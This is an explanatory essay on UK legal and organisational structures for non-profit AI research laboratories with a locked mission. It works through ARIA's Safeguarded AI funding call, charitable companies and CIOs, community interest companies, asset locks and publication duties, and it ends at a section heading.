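# Legal and organisational structures for non-profit AI research bodies with a locked mission

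## What a mission lock is, and why an AI research body might need one

A mission lock is any legal or organisational device that makes a body's purpose hard to change or abandon. It may be a clause in a constitution that members can alter only with great difficulty, a rule about where money and patents may go, or a veto held by an outside person. Founders of public-interest organisations use mission locks because they expect to leave or be outvoted one day, and because a body that needs money will eventually be offered it with conditions. More is at stake in AI research, because the same result can be worth a fortune to a private buyer and do serious harm if used carelessly.

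### ARIA's call for a new organisation

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder that Parliament created to back ambitious research, recently tried to fund a new body of this kind. The original plan for its £59m Safeguarded AI programme was to surround powerful AI systems with mathematical proofs, so that an electricity grid operator, for example, could use a system's output without having to trust the system. There was no obvious organisation to do the machine learning part of the plan, so ARIA decided to fund a new one.

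ARIA began its search for founders in August 2024 with its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024). It wanted a single UK non-profit, either new or affiliated to an existing body, with a diverse board whose "sole mission" would be to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity at large.

ARIA then offered funding in two stages. On 2 April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered a total of £1m to up to five teams, who would spend three and a half months planning the organisation. ARIA said it might also cover legal advice on incorporation, which it does not usually pay for. On 25 June, a second document of the same name, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened the main competition for a single £18m grant to one organisation, for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants could use up to ten pages to answer the technical questions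 and up to forty for the organisational ones.

That ratio is unusual for a science grant. ARIA's reason was that the research, if it succeeded, would produce capabilities with a substantial risk of misuse, and somebody would repeatedly have to decide whether to publish a paper, license a tool or hand over a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system). The agency wanted to know who would make those decisions and what would keep them honest ten years later.

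ARIA barred for-profit companies from applying to run the work and universities from housing it directly. It explained in a one-sentence footnote that it did not expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. Both could still take part by creating an affiliated non-profit, and ARIA cited the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of what academic institutions might set up. An affiliate could share a brand, funding and licences with its parent, but it had to have a separate board and legal structure. It is unclear how much this would have achieved. An AI company could have founded the affiliate, paid part of its bills and licensed technology to it, leaving only the affiliate's board between the company's commercial interests and the research.

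Applicants also had to show that other funders would contribute at least 20% of ARIA's sum, or £3.6m, on condition that ARIA paid its share. This requirement was partly meant to make the organisation more independent of ARIA. But every new funder is also a new source of pressure. ARIA seems to have recognised this, because it asked how the organisation would obtain enough money and computing power without compromising its governance.

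The other organisational questions cover most of the subject. Which type of legal entity would stop future profit incentives from compromising the mission? How would the founders make any feature that mattered, such as non-profit status, "as far as possible, immutable"? How would the organisation select and replace its board, and what would give board members a reason to do their duty? How would it avoid losing control of its intellectual property through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence? "We don't have the answers to what the most robust governance structure looks like," ARIA wrote in April, and it warned that it might not award the £18m to anyone.

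ARIA's own wording had already varied slightly by then. An undated later version of the August notice, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, omits the word "non-profit" and gives the board a "key mission" instead of a sole one. The April call restored both original phrases. Edits to a recruitment notice probably mean little, but the difference would matter in a constitution because directors could weigh a key mission against other missions, which a sole mission would not allow.

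ARIA paid a handful of teams to draw up plans, but it never awarded the £18m. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. The most advanced AI models had improved faster than he had expected when the programme began, and he now thought that many of the capabilities ARIA wanted from the new organisation would arrive soon without it. He also thought the agency would probably select no team, and a colleague suggested stopping at once. His successor, Nora Ammann, gives the same reason in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), and adds that the £18m went to software tools for mathematical verification. On its funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA now invites proposals for cybersecurity work from universities, industry and non-profits.

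So there was no winning design to test. The cancellation does not count against any legal structure, since the reason ARIA gave concerned the pace of AI, not the quality of any governance plan. Any founder of a similar body will still have to answer the same questions.

### What non-profit status protects

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out the usual explanation for why a funder would expect a non-profit to be safer. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent article in the Columbia Law Review, still describes his account as the leading economic theory of why non-profits exist.

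Contract failure is Hansmann's term for the problem buyers face when they cannot check what they have paid for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* illustrates it with a gift for famine relief in a foreign country. The donor never sees the food arrive, so the owners of a for-profit company could deliver less than they promised and keep the difference.

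Non-profits are bound by the non-distribution constraint, the rule that a body may earn a surplus but may not pay it to its owners, members or controllers. The people in charge therefore gain much less by skimping, and a donor who knows this has some reason to prefer a non-profit. The same reasoning applies to nursing care, where the patient may be unable to judge the service. *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) also gives the example of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid.

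AI safety research fits this picture fairly well. A funder pays for work that is supposed to benefit the public, but neither the funder nor the public can easily tell whether a laboratory withheld a result because it was dangerous or because a commercial partner wanted exclusive access to it.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, however, argues that Hansmann conflated donors with customers, and that contract failure helps explain only the non-profits that serve donors. If so, the theory suits a laboratory funded by grants better than one that sells access to its models, and the first kind of laboratory can turn into the second within a few years. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits, and it objects to comparing what managers of each would personally gain from cheating. On that view, a funder learns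 rather little about an applicant from its non-profit status.

Even if Hansmann is right, the non-distribution constraint offers narrow protection, because it removes only the temptation to pay dividends. A director may still want a higher salary, a bigger institute, a famous result or a good job at a company. A funder that supplies most of the budget can also steer the research by hinting that it may not renew its funding, and the constraint doesn't prevent this because no surplus is distributed.

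The constraint on payments to members may also be easier to remove than it looks. Many British non-profits are companies limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders and whose members promise a small sum towards the company's debts if it is wound up. Having no shareholders does not by itself prevent a company from paying its members. If only a clause in the company's constitution forbids these payments, the members can vote to delete it.

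### Purpose, assets and control

A founder who wants more than non-profit status has to decide which of three things to lock. A device that locks one may leave the others unprotected.

The obvious thing to lock is the body's purpose. This is set out in the objects, the clause of a constitution that states what the body exists to do, and a lock makes that clause hard to rewrite. It is difficult to decide how specific the objects should be. Objects such as "to develop AI for the benefit of humanity" would permit almost anything, including most of what a commercial laboratory does, but very specific objects go out of date. For example, ARIA was recruiting founders for its machine-learning agenda in August 2024 and had given the agenda up by the end of November 2025. An organisation whose objects recited that agenda would still have been committed to a programme that its main funder no longer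 thought worth funding. This is an argument for locking the goal (AI that people can safely rely on, for instance) and leaving the technical means to the board.

An asset lock is a rule that a body may transfer its assets only for full value, for its purpose, or to a similarly bound body. For an AI laboratory, the assets include cash, patents, data, software and the weights of trained models. The rule stops insiders from giving these away or selling them cheaply to themselves. It does not stop a sale at a fair price, which could leave the laboratory with money but without the research. OpenAI's restructuring made this worry famous. An asset lock also cannot stop researchers from resigning and taking what they know with them.

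Control means the power to choose and remove the board and to amend the constitution. ARIA's question about board replacement is about control. A lock on control might reserve some board seats for outside bodies to fill, or require an independent person's consent before the board can change certain clauses. Founders are probably most likely to neglect this lock, because at the start they hold control and trust themselves with it. Yet the locks on objects and assets largely depend on it. People who can amend the constitution can loosen both, unless the general law or an outsider stops them. Even if no clause changes, the board decides week by week what the objects mean in practice, which projects to fund and which partners to accept.

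### Members, trustees and regulators

In the UK, control of a non-profit usually falls to two groups of people, with a public regulator sometimes standing behind them.

The board runs the organisation. It approves budgets, appoints the chief executive and answers for what the organisation does. Board members are directors in a company and trustees in a charity, whatever the charity's legal form, so those of a charitable company are both.

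Members, in the legal sense, hold the votes that change the constitution. They are easy to overlook because in many small non-profits they are the same people as the board. If a research company's seven directors are its only members, six of them could rewrite its purpose, since a change to a company's constitution normally needs 75% of the votes, unless another rule prevented it. If the company had forty members, most of them outside the board, the directors would have to persuade people who might say no. This protection is weaker if the board decides who becomes a member, because it could admit its supporters before the vote.

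Only some kinds of body have a regulator. The Charity Commission registers and supervises charities in England and Wales, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own charity regulators. Community interest companies, which are not charities but have a statutory asset lock, have a separate regulator. An ordinary company limited by guarantee that is neither a charity nor a community interest company has no public official whose job is to check whether it still pursues its mission. Companies House, the national registry, keeps the company's filings but does not make that check.

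Charity is a legal status rather than a type of organisation. A body has this status if its purposes are exclusively charitable and benefit the public. Several legal forms can qualify, including trusts, companies limited by guarantee and unincorporated associations (groups of people who agree on rules without creating a separate legal person). The charitable incorporated organisation, or CIO, is a corporate form that only charities can use.

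ARIA's list of possible structures for its applicants mixes legal form with status. It puts the "charitable foundation" beside the trust and the CIO, although this is a name that both trusts and companies use, not a separate legal form. It also omits the charitable company limited by guarantee. A founder has to choose both a form and a status, and the status often matters more to the mission because it subjects the organisation to a regulator and a body of law.

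### Four views of what should hold the mission

Proposals for locking a research body's mission differ on how to do it. Some would register the body as a charity, so that charity law and a public regulator protect its purpose. Others prefer a community interest company or another form with an asset lock, which keeps the wealth inside the organisation while leaving it freer to trade. A third group would appoint a guardian, a separate person or organisation with the power to veto changes or to appoint and remove directors. Sceptics reply that legal locks fail when money or computing power runs short, and that founders should worry more about who funds the body, who works there and what those people stand to gain.

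## The case for a registered charity

Charitable status stops members from voting themselves the right to the organisation's profits, which the members of an ordinary non-profit company may be able to do. The ban on paying out a charity's profits is part of the general law, so its members cannot remove it.

### What charitable status adds

The Charity Commission's *Charity types*, a guide for founders in England and Wales, explains that a charitable company, unlike a commercial one, cannot distribute a surplus to its members or shareholders and can use its assets only for its charitable purposes. So nobody can profit from a research charity simply by owning it. A business that wants to profit from the charity's work needs a contract or a licence, and the trustees must be able to defend the terms.

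The Charities Act 2011 also requires every one of a charity's purposes to be for the public benefit, as the Charity Commission's *Public benefit rules for charities* explains. This comes close to the "sole mission" that ARIA wanted. A charity cannot have earning a return for its backers as one of its purposes. An ordinary company could have that purpose alongside making AI safe, and its directors could favour whichever suited them.

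A charity's trustees have a legal duty to pursue its purposes. The Charity Commission's *Research by Higher Education Institutions* (June 2009) is a guide for universities, but it draws on case law that covers any research charity. It treats activities outside a charity's aims as a breach of trust. The trustees must stop the activity, move it to a non-charitable subsidiary, or update the charity's objects, which usually requires the Commission's consent. If the largest funder of an AI safety laboratory asked it to spend a year improving a chatbot for reasons unrelated to safety, the directors of an ordinary non-profit might agree, and normally only its members could object. Charity trustees who agreed would be in breach of trust, and a public regulator could intervene.

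Charities also get tax relief on donations and on trading that directly carries out their purposes. This helps to protect the mission, because a charity that gave up its status would lose the relief.

Founders who want charitable status to protect their mission have to write objects that exclude some kinds of research. Universities are charities, yet ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance. Their objects tend to be very broad, such as the promotion of arts, sciences and learning, and would cover almost any research, including research that mainly interested a company. A laboratory whose object was to develop AI that people can safely rely on could do a much narrower range of research.

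### Choosing a legal form

Charities in England and Wales usually take one of four legal forms. Two of these, the charitable trust and the unincorporated association, are not legal persons. In a trust, a small group of trustees holds money or property under a deed and makes all the decisions, including how to appoint new trustees. In an unincorporated association, the members usually vote on who runs it.

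An unincorporated charity does not suit an AI laboratory. The Charity Commission's *Change your charity structure* explains that such a charity cannot enter into contracts in its own name, so its trustees sign them personally and can be liable if something goes wrong. A laboratory might rent millions of pounds' worth of computing power, and few people would accept personal liability for a contract that large. *CLGs CIOs CICs understanding legal structures*, from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends incorporation once a charity wants to employ people, own land or make major contracts. A trust could still be useful as a separate fund that makes grants to the laboratory.

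That leaves the charitable company limited by guarantee and the CIO. Both are legal persons, so they can hire staff and sign contracts themselves, and their trustees are generally not liable for their debts. A company registers with Companies House and, once its income reaches £5,000 a year, with the Charity Commission as well. A CIO registers only with the Commission and does not legally exist until it is registered.

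The wait could matter because ARIA planned to sign its grant within four weeks of telling the winner. A new team could have formed a company in a few days, but the Commission can take months to decide on an application. Until then, there would have been no CIO to sign the grant. A company may also find it easier to borrow, because lenders can use Companies House to look up the charges (debts secured on property) it has already granted. There is no equivalent public register for CIOs.

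A CIO has one advantage over a charitable company as a mission lock. Only charities can be CIOs, so a CIO's members cannot keep the organisation and drop its charitable status. The founders of a charitable company rely on charity law to stop it from becoming an ordinary company.

A CIO can follow the foundation model, in which the trustees are the only members, or the association model, which has a wider membership. A founder who is worried about the board should probably prefer the association model, or a company with outside members. But the Charity Commission notes that a CIO can later amend its constitution to adopt the other model, so an association's members could vote away their own role.

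The "charitable foundation" on ARIA's list is only a name, which a CIO of either model can use too, so it is not a further option. There are also some rarer forms. The Wildlife Trusts (2022) include the charitable community benefit society in a guide for local groups, and ICAEW's *Registering a charity* mentions charities whose governing document is a statute or a charter. A Royal Charter creates a corporation by formal grant from the Crown, and many universities have one. The Crown usually grants charters to established institutions, so a new laboratory could not count on getting one.

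Scotland and Northern Ireland each have their own charity law. Scotland's equivalent of the CIO is the Scottish charitable incorporated organisation. In Northern Ireland, the official guide *Set up a charity* lists only the trust, the association and the company as main types, so a founder there who wants a charity with legal personality would normally form a company. Some charities register in more than one country. UK Biobank, a company limited by guarantee that holds health data for researchers, gives both an English and a Scottish charity number in its *Report and Financial Statements* (2025).

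The main forms in England and Wales compare as follows.

| | Trust | Unincorporated association | Company limited by guarantee | Foundation CIO | Association CIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trustees personally liable | Yes | Yes | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no |
| Who holds the votes | Trustees | Members | Members, who may be the trustees alone or a wider group | Trustees, as the only members | Trustees and other members |
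| Where it registers | Charity Commission, if income is at least £5,000 a year | Charity Commission, if income is at least £5,000 a year | Companies House, and the Charity Commission if income is at least £5,000 a year | Charity Commission, whatever its income | Charity Commission, whatever its income |
| Set-up | Trust deed that names some starting money or property | Constitution | Articles of association | Constitution on or close to the Commission's foundation model | Constitution on or close to the Commission's association model |
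| Contracts and staff | Through the trustees personally | Through the trustees personally | In its own name | In its own name | In its own name |
| Borrowing | Through the trustees personally | Through the trustees personally | In its own name, with a public register of charges | In its own name, without a public register of charges | In its own name, without a public register of charges |

### When research counts as charitable

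Research is not automatically charitable. One of the leading cases on when it qualifies is *Re Hopkins' Will Trusts* (1965). Evelyn Hopkins had left money to a society that encouraged people to study the evidence that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays, and Wilberforce J upheld the gift as educational. Under his test, as given in the Charity Commission's *Analysis of the law underpinning The Advancement of Education* (2008), research is charitable if it has educational value for the researcher, leads to something that will enter "the store of educational material", or improves "the sum of communicable knowledge" in an area that education may cover. The gift still has an entry in the Charity Commission's register, *MRS EVELYN MAY HOPKINS' GIFT*, which gives its object as finding the Bacon-Shakespeare manuscripts.

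Slade J later set three conditions for a research trust to be charitable, which he repeated in *McGovern v Attorney General* (1982). The subject must be useful to study, the founders must contemplate that the knowledge will reach other people, and the research must benefit the public or a sufficiently important section of it. He added that a court would readily assume an intention to share the results unless the context suggested otherwise.

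AI research should have no difficulty meeting the requirement of usefulness. The Charity Commission's *Charitable purposes* lists research foundations and scientific institutes among the bodies that can advance education. In the 1940s House of Lords case *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue*, one of the judges also took the view that institutes for scientific research would generally be charities. Research can be charitable even if its hypothesis turns out to be false, so a laboratory that spent five years trying to prove that a type of AI system was safe, and then published its failure to do so, could still have done charitable research.

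### A laboratory that has to keep secrets

Sharing the results is much harder for an AI laboratory. ARIA expected its new organisation to work in a secure environment, with serious measures to prevent leaks of model weights and even of specific ideas for algorithms. But the Commission's research guidance requires charities to disseminate any useful knowledge they gain. If the results reach too few people to benefit the public, the research is not charitable. A laboratory that planned to keep everything secret would almost certainly fail this test.

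Most laboratories would not need to go that far, and the Charity Commission takes a broad view of dissemination. Where a charity's aims go beyond education, it may be enough to put the results to practical use for the public. This suits ARIA's original plan quite well, because the laboratory could have released narrow tools, such as a controller for an electricity grid, along with their mathematical proofs, while keeping the powerful model to itself. But if its objects had been limited to advancing education, it would have struggled to argue that a working grid controller shared knowledge. Founders in this position should probably add another charitable purpose, such as saving lives.

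A model's weights also seem unlikely to be "knowledge" in the sense the judges meant. A biology laboratory can publish what it learns about a virus without posting samples to anyone who asks. The Francis Crick Institute's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025) lists infection after a breach of high-level biological containment among the risks the institute manages. The institute is a charity, and it would be odd if it had to hand out the contents of its secure laboratories to remain one. An AI charity could similarly argue that it meets its duty by publishing how a model behaves and how researchers tested it. This is only an analogy, though, since the guidance predates the problem and does not discuss weights.

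Dangerous findings are more difficult because the knowledge itself can do harm. Suppose researchers discovered a simple way to remove the safety training from every leading AI model. They could delay publication until developers had fixed the flaw. The Commission normally expects charities that collaborate with commercial sponsors to share results within six months, and a longer delay needs a stronger justification. A delay that protects the public ought to be easier to justify than one that protects a sponsor's profits.

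The laboratory could also restrict who reads the finding. The Commission allows charities to give access only to research institutions and to people with sufficient reason to study the material. But it had results of limited interest in mind, and it expects the charity to catalogue the material and make its existence known. Even that might reveal too much, because knowing that a simple method existed would encourage other people to look for it.

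The public benefit requirement also supports withholding. According to the Charity Commission's *Public benefit*, any harm that results from a charity's purpose must not outweigh the benefit. The judges in the anti-vivisection case similarly weighed the suffering of animals against the medical value of experiments. If publishing a method would do more harm than good, it would be strange for charity law to demand it. However, the rule applies to a charity's purposes, not its individual papers. Neither *Hopkins* nor *McGovern* was about research withheld for safety, and the Commission's research guidance mostly treats secrecy as something that commercial partners want.

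A sensible laboratory would therefore publish by default, state in advance when it would make exceptions, and record its reasons each time. It should also keep any promise of secrecy out of its objects, because Slade J's assumption that results will be shared applies only when nothing indicates otherwise. With these precautions, occasionally withholding results would probably be compatible with charitable status.

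The Commission's approach to supervision supports this. It does not normally reopen a research contract. If it has reason to, it looks at whether the trustees followed a robust process, kept adequate records and managed their conflicts of interest, and it sees little reason to intervene in a decision that a reasonable board could have made. It would presumably treat a decision about releasing a model similarly. Cautious trustees should find this reassuring, but it also means a board could hide a commercial motive behind a plausible safety argument.

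### Private benefit and trading

Companies that pay for research often want something in return. A charity can provide it if the private benefit is incidental, which the Charity Commission takes to mean necessary, reasonable in amount and in the charity's interests. A company can still make a significant return, as long as this results from something the charity did to further its aims.

An AI company might offer the laboratory computing power in exchange for seeing its results two months before everyone else. The Commission counts early access as a private benefit, so the trustees would have to show why they needed to grant it. They would find it much harder to defend an exclusive licence that stopped the charity from publishing or using its own results, though charitable status does not completely rule one out. The Commission judges trustees on what they could reasonably have known at the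 time, so if the licence later turned out to be worth ten times what anyone had expected, that would not by itself show that they had done anything wrong.

Charities can trade more freely than many founders assume. In *Incorporated Council of Law Reporting For England And Wales v Attorney-General* (1971), the Court of Appeal accepted as a charity a body that sold subscriptions to law reports. Its purposes were charitable and it did not distribute its profits to members. A laboratory that sold safety-tested software to hospitals could make a similar argument. It could trade on a large scale and charge more than its costs, so long as a sufficient section of the public could still benefit at that price.

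If the laboratory wanted to earn a substantial income from trading just to raise money, for example by renting spare computing power to advertisers, it would normally have to do so through a separate, non-charitable company. That company could donate its profits to the charity, which would reduce or remove the company's corporation tax bill. The charity would have to charge the company market rates for using research resources, and the trustees should refuse even a market-rate deal that would seriously damage the charity's own work.

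Using a subsidiary does not seem to remove the commercial pressure if the charity comes to depend on it for most of its income. The trustees would then have to decide whether to refuse computers and researchers to the company that funds the charity's salaries, and the rule about protecting charitable work would help only if they were willing to apply it.

### Trustee pay and political activity

Trustees are normally volunteers. They can claim expenses, but a charity needs specific legal authority to pay them, for example from its constitution or the Commission. This is awkward for a founder who wants to sit on the board and be paid as chief executive.

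Some research charities include their director on the board. The Rosalind Franklin Institute's *Governance* describes a twelve-member board made up of the director, a chair, seven independent trustees and three members nominated by other organisations. CCDC's *Articles of Association*, from a crystallography data centre in Cambridge, permit payments to a research institution that employs a trustee, unless the institution is a company with share capital. A similar clause would let an AI laboratory pay a trustee's university without also permitting payments to an AI company that employs a trustee.

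Supporters can reasonably argue that unpaid trustees are an advantage because they have no salary to lose if they disagree with a funder. But volunteers have limited time, and deciding whether an AI system is safe to release could require days of reading and expert advice. The laboratory might have to make several such decisions a year.

Political activity causes more trouble for a body that wants to change how governments treat AI. In *McGovern v Attorney-General*, one object of Amnesty International's trust was to secure the release of prisoners of conscience. Slade J held that this was political because it meant persuading governments to reverse their decisions. He accepted that research into human rights could be charitable if the trust shared its results, but he refused the whole trust charitable status because of the political object.

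AI safety researchers often move from studying a danger to demanding laws against it, so they need to know when an educational purpose becomes political. *Southwood v Attorney General*, a Court of Appeal case that the Charity Commission discusses in its legal analysis, gives some guidance. The court accepted that education could start from the premise that peace is preferable to war, but the purpose became political when it included promoting unilateral disarmament, a controversial way of achieving peace. By the same reasoning, an AI charity could start from the premise that AI should be safe, but it could not exist to secure a ban on large models.

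A registered charity can support particular policies that help it carry out its charitable purposes, provided that it remains independent. This requirement gives the mission some protection. Charities may not promote government policy for political advantage, so the trustees of a state-funded laboratory have a legal reason to refuse if ministers ask them to do so.

### The Francis Crick Institute

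The Francis Crick Institute, which ARIA cited as an example for applicants, is a large research charity with an unusual legal form. According to the institute, it is a company limited by shares, and its shareholders are Cancer Research UK, the charitable foundation Wellcome, the government research funder UK Research and Innovation, and three London universities. The shareholders cannot receive dividends because the company is a charity. A new charitable company has to be limited by guarantee, so a founder today would be more likely to copy the form of the Rosalind Franklin Institute, which is also a joint venture. Its *Strategic Report and Financial Statements 2024-2025* (2026) describes it as a charitable company limited by guarantee.

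According to the Charity Commission's *Governing document THE FRANCIS CRICK INSTITUTE LIMITED*, the Crick's objects are to advance human health and education through biomedical research and innovation, including discovering and applying treatments. This wording would let the institute count a new medicine as a public benefit in its own right, alongside the paper that describes it. It is a useful model for an AI laboratory that may have to release tools instead of findings. The objects also cover all aspects of biomedical research, so the trustees are free to choose the science.

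Each of the Francis Crick Institute's six shareholders may nominate a trustee, and there are currently six independent trustees, including the chair. None of the trustees receives a salary, and the chief executive is not on the board. Staff can earn much more than most people expect of a charity. The Charity Commission's *THE FRANCIS CRICK INSTITUTE LIMITED* shows two employees with total benefits between £450,000 and £500,000. The institute generally aims to pay at or below the middle of the range for comparable private and independent employers, but it will pay more for important roles.

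The Crick has also kept its charitable status while doing commercial work. It has three wholly owned subsidiaries, one for general trading, one for property and one that managed the construction of its building. In the year to March 2025, it put £2m into Enara Bio, a company that grew out of one of its laboratories. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE FRANCIS CRICK INSTITUTE LIMITED* shows that the Crick's income from other trading activities rose from £3.45m in 2020/21 to £15.44m in 2024/25, only about 6% of its total income of £246m.

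The Crick is a less helpful guide to decisions about dangerous technology. It has a board committee for the ethical implications of its research, but the committee received no referrals in 2024/25 and did not meet. That may be reasonable for a biomedical institute, which has outside regulators and long-established rules for hazardous work. An AI laboratory of the kind ARIA wanted would have needed its equivalent committee to meet often.

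Charitable status does not make the Crick independent of its funders. Its shareholders fund the institute under a joint venture agreement, and core funding of £142.7m made up about 58% of its income in 2024/25. They can also nominate half of the present board and, like the members of any company, can vote to change its constitution. The register records amendments in 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2024. This arrangement is probably tolerable because there are six shareholders with different interests, so none can easily steer the institute alone. By contrast, a laboratory that only just met ARIA's requirement for outside funding would have received five-sixths of its first £21.6m from ARIA.

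## The case for a community interest company or another asset-locked form

A laboratory that sells software, pays its founder to sit on the board and keeps many of its findings secret might qualify as a charity, but its trustees would have to justify each of these practices under charity law. Supporters of the community interest company (CIC) think it would spare a founder most of this trouble, because its asset lock would keep the laboratory's wealth out of private hands while leaving the directors fairly free in how they run it.

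Parliament created the community interest company (CIC) in the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004*, and ministers added detailed rules in *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005*. A CIC is a limited company with some extra obligations. Under the part of the Act headed *Community interest companies*, it cannot be a charity, even if all its purposes are charitable.

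### What a CIC lets a laboratory do

A CIC can trade just to raise money without setting up a separate company, which a charity would normally have to do. The Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Information Pack* (2026) explains that a company can qualify as a CIC through how it uses its profits, even if its products do nothing for the community. An AI laboratory could therefore rent spare computing power to advertisers and spend the proceeds on safety research.

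A CIC can also pay its directors more easily than a charity can, which the Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies gives as one reason a founder might choose a CIC. It can pay them like any other company, as long as the pay is reasonable and the company discloses it every year. In AI, a reasonable salary could still be very large, because laboratories compete with rich companies for the same researchers.

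CIC law also has no equivalent of the rule that research charities must share useful knowledge. A CIC can withhold a finding as long as its activities still benefit the community. The Regulator may consider any harm those activities could cause, which would help a laboratory that withheld a dangerous method.

Each CIC must file a public report with its annual accounts. The report must describe how the company has benefited the community, any steps it took to consult the people its work affects, what it paid its directors, and any assets it transferred for less than they were worth. A laboratory could probably write this report without revealing a technical result. But if it gave a valuable model to another asset-locked body for free, it would have to publish an estimate of the model's value.

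Registration involves little paperwork. The founders send Companies House the usual company documents and a statement of how the company will benefit the community, and pay £115 if they apply online. Companies House cannot register the company until the Regulator agrees, so there is no same-day service. A team that had to sign a grant within ARIA's four-week deadline could form an ordinary company first and convert it into a CIC later for £45. A careful funder would make the conversion a condition of the grant, because the company would have no statutory lock until it converted.

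### The community interest test

The Regulator of Community Interest Companies, a public official, decides which companies qualify. A company passes the community interest test if a reasonable person might consider that it carries on its activities for the benefit of the community. The word "might" makes the test generous, because the Regulator can find that a company passes without believing that it does any good. The community can be the whole population, and the Regulator's staff give research into environmental pollution as an example of a suitable purpose, so research into making AI safe should pass easily.

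Much work unrelated to safety would also pass the community interest test. A company that built chatbots and spent its profits on hospitals could be a CIC. The law does not require a CIC to adopt any particular objects, so founders who want to lock in a research mission must write it into them. Members then cannot change the objects without the Regulator's approval.

CICs face tighter limits than charities on political work. Under *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005*, promoting or opposing a change in the law does not count as benefiting the community unless it is incidental to other work that does. A CIC laboratory could probably respond to a government consultation on AI testing, but a group that existed mainly to press for AI legislation could not be a CIC.

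### How the asset lock works

Every CIC must have an asset lock in its articles of association (a company's constitution), and the members cannot remove it. *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* prescribes a clause that bans the company from transferring assets for less than full consideration, meaning their market value, with some exceptions. The company can give assets away, or sell them below market value, to a charity, another CIC or a similar asset-locked body if its articles name the recipient or the Regulator consents. It can also make other transfers below market value that benefit the community.

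A laboratory might need this last exception to release a model's weights to the public for free, but whether it would need the Regulator's consent is not entirely clear. The prescribed clause mentions consent only for transfers to an unnamed asset-locked body. According to the official *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, updated in April 2025, the Regulator must also approve transfers for the benefit of the community, so a cautious laboratory would ask for consent.

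The lock covers more than outright sales. *Consent to asset transfer other than for full consideration*, the form for requesting consent from the Regulator of Community Interest Companies, defines a transfer to include the creation of a right over any property. An exclusive licence to use a model would presumably count, so a director could not lawfully license the laboratory's best work to her own start-up at a low price. Paying staff or suppliers far more than their work is worth can also breach the lock.

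Lenders can reach a CIC's assets more easily than insiders can. A CIC can use its assets as security for a loan, and it must pay its debts even if that means selling what it owns. A laboratory that borrowed against its patents to pay for computing power could lose the patents if it defaulted.

When a solvent CIC closes, it pays its creditors first. Any shareholders entitled to a share of what remains can then receive no more than the company originally received for their shares. The rest goes to the asset-locked body named in the articles or, if none is named, to a body the Regulator selects after consulting the directors and members.

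Founders can tighten the standard asset lock. The Regulations allow them to limit transfers below market value to charities, rather than permitting them to any asset-locked body, and founders can add stricter conditions of their own. A laboratory that named an AI safety charity in its articles as the recipient of its remaining assets would have a good chance of keeping its money and patents in the field after it closed.

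### Guarantee or shares

A founder has to choose at the start between a CIC limited by guarantee and one limited by shares, because neither can later convert into the other. A CIC limited by guarantee normally pays no dividends. A CIC limited by shares can adopt articles that allow dividends only to asset-locked bodies, or also to private investors up to a cap.

The cap is now 35% of the company's distributable profits. If a laboratory had distributable profits of £1m, it could pay its private shareholders £350,000 and would have to keep the other £650,000. The cap does not cover dividends to a charity that holds shares and is a named recipient of the company's assets.

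The cap is less strict than it appears, because the 2005 Regulations define distributable profits as those a company has accumulated over time, not just in a single year. If the laboratory earned nothing the following year and had not spent the £650,000, it could apparently pay out 35% of that, or £227,500. After five annual dividends, the investors would have received about £884,000 of the original £1m. The laboratory could avoid this by spending its profits on research straight away, but the cap does not require it to.

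Investors used to face a second limit, which capped the dividend on each share at a percentage of what the company had originally received for it. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 21st July 2014* (2014), a minister complained that a £1 share could earn at most 20p a year, however profitable the company was. Under that rule, shareholders who had put £500,000 into the laboratory could have received only £100,000 of its £1m. *The Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2014* (2014) abolished the limit from 1 October 2014, so the same shareholders could now receive £350,000.

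Ministers wanted the change to attract more investment. According to Pioneers Post's *New rules could 'open the investment floodgates' for Community Interest Companies* (2013), only about 12% of CICs had a form that let them pay private investors at the time. But the change also applied to dividends from existing CICs, including any whose founders had relied on the old limit. The Regulator can also alter the 35% cap with a minister's approval. Founders who want a limit that the government cannot relax can write a lower one into their articles.

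Investors can still profit from a CIC limited by guarantee by lending to it. Either kind of CIC can pay interest linked to its profits or turnover, up to 20% a year. On a £5m loan, this could come to £1m a year. A cloud computing company that lent to a laboratory could therefore profit substantially from its commercial success without owning any of it.

A CIC that can pay dividends to private investors is not a non-profit, because it breaks the non-distribution constraint. It would presumably have been ineligible for ARIA's £18m. A CIC limited by guarantee has a much better claim to be a non-profit.

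### Ways to stop being a CIC

A CIC cannot turn back into an ordinary company. Under the 2004 Act, it can dissolve, or it can become a charity if the Regulator decides that it is eligible. The Act also leaves room for a third option, although the official guidance presents these two as the only ones. The members can pass a special resolution to convert the CIC into a community benefit society, as long as the society has a statutory asset lock. The Financial Conduct Authority, which registers co-operatives and similar societies, describes this route in its *Registration Function under the Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014 Guide* (2024).

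However a CIC ends, the law still restricts what happens to its assets. This comes close to the immutability that ARIA asked for. Only a change in the law could release the company from these restrictions, although the dividend reforms show that such changes happen.

A charitable company in England and Wales can also become a CIC, with the Charity Commission's consent. Property it held before the conversion must stay in a charitable trust, so a laboratory could not use the conversion to free its earlier donations from charity law.

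### Community benefit societies and plain guarantee companies

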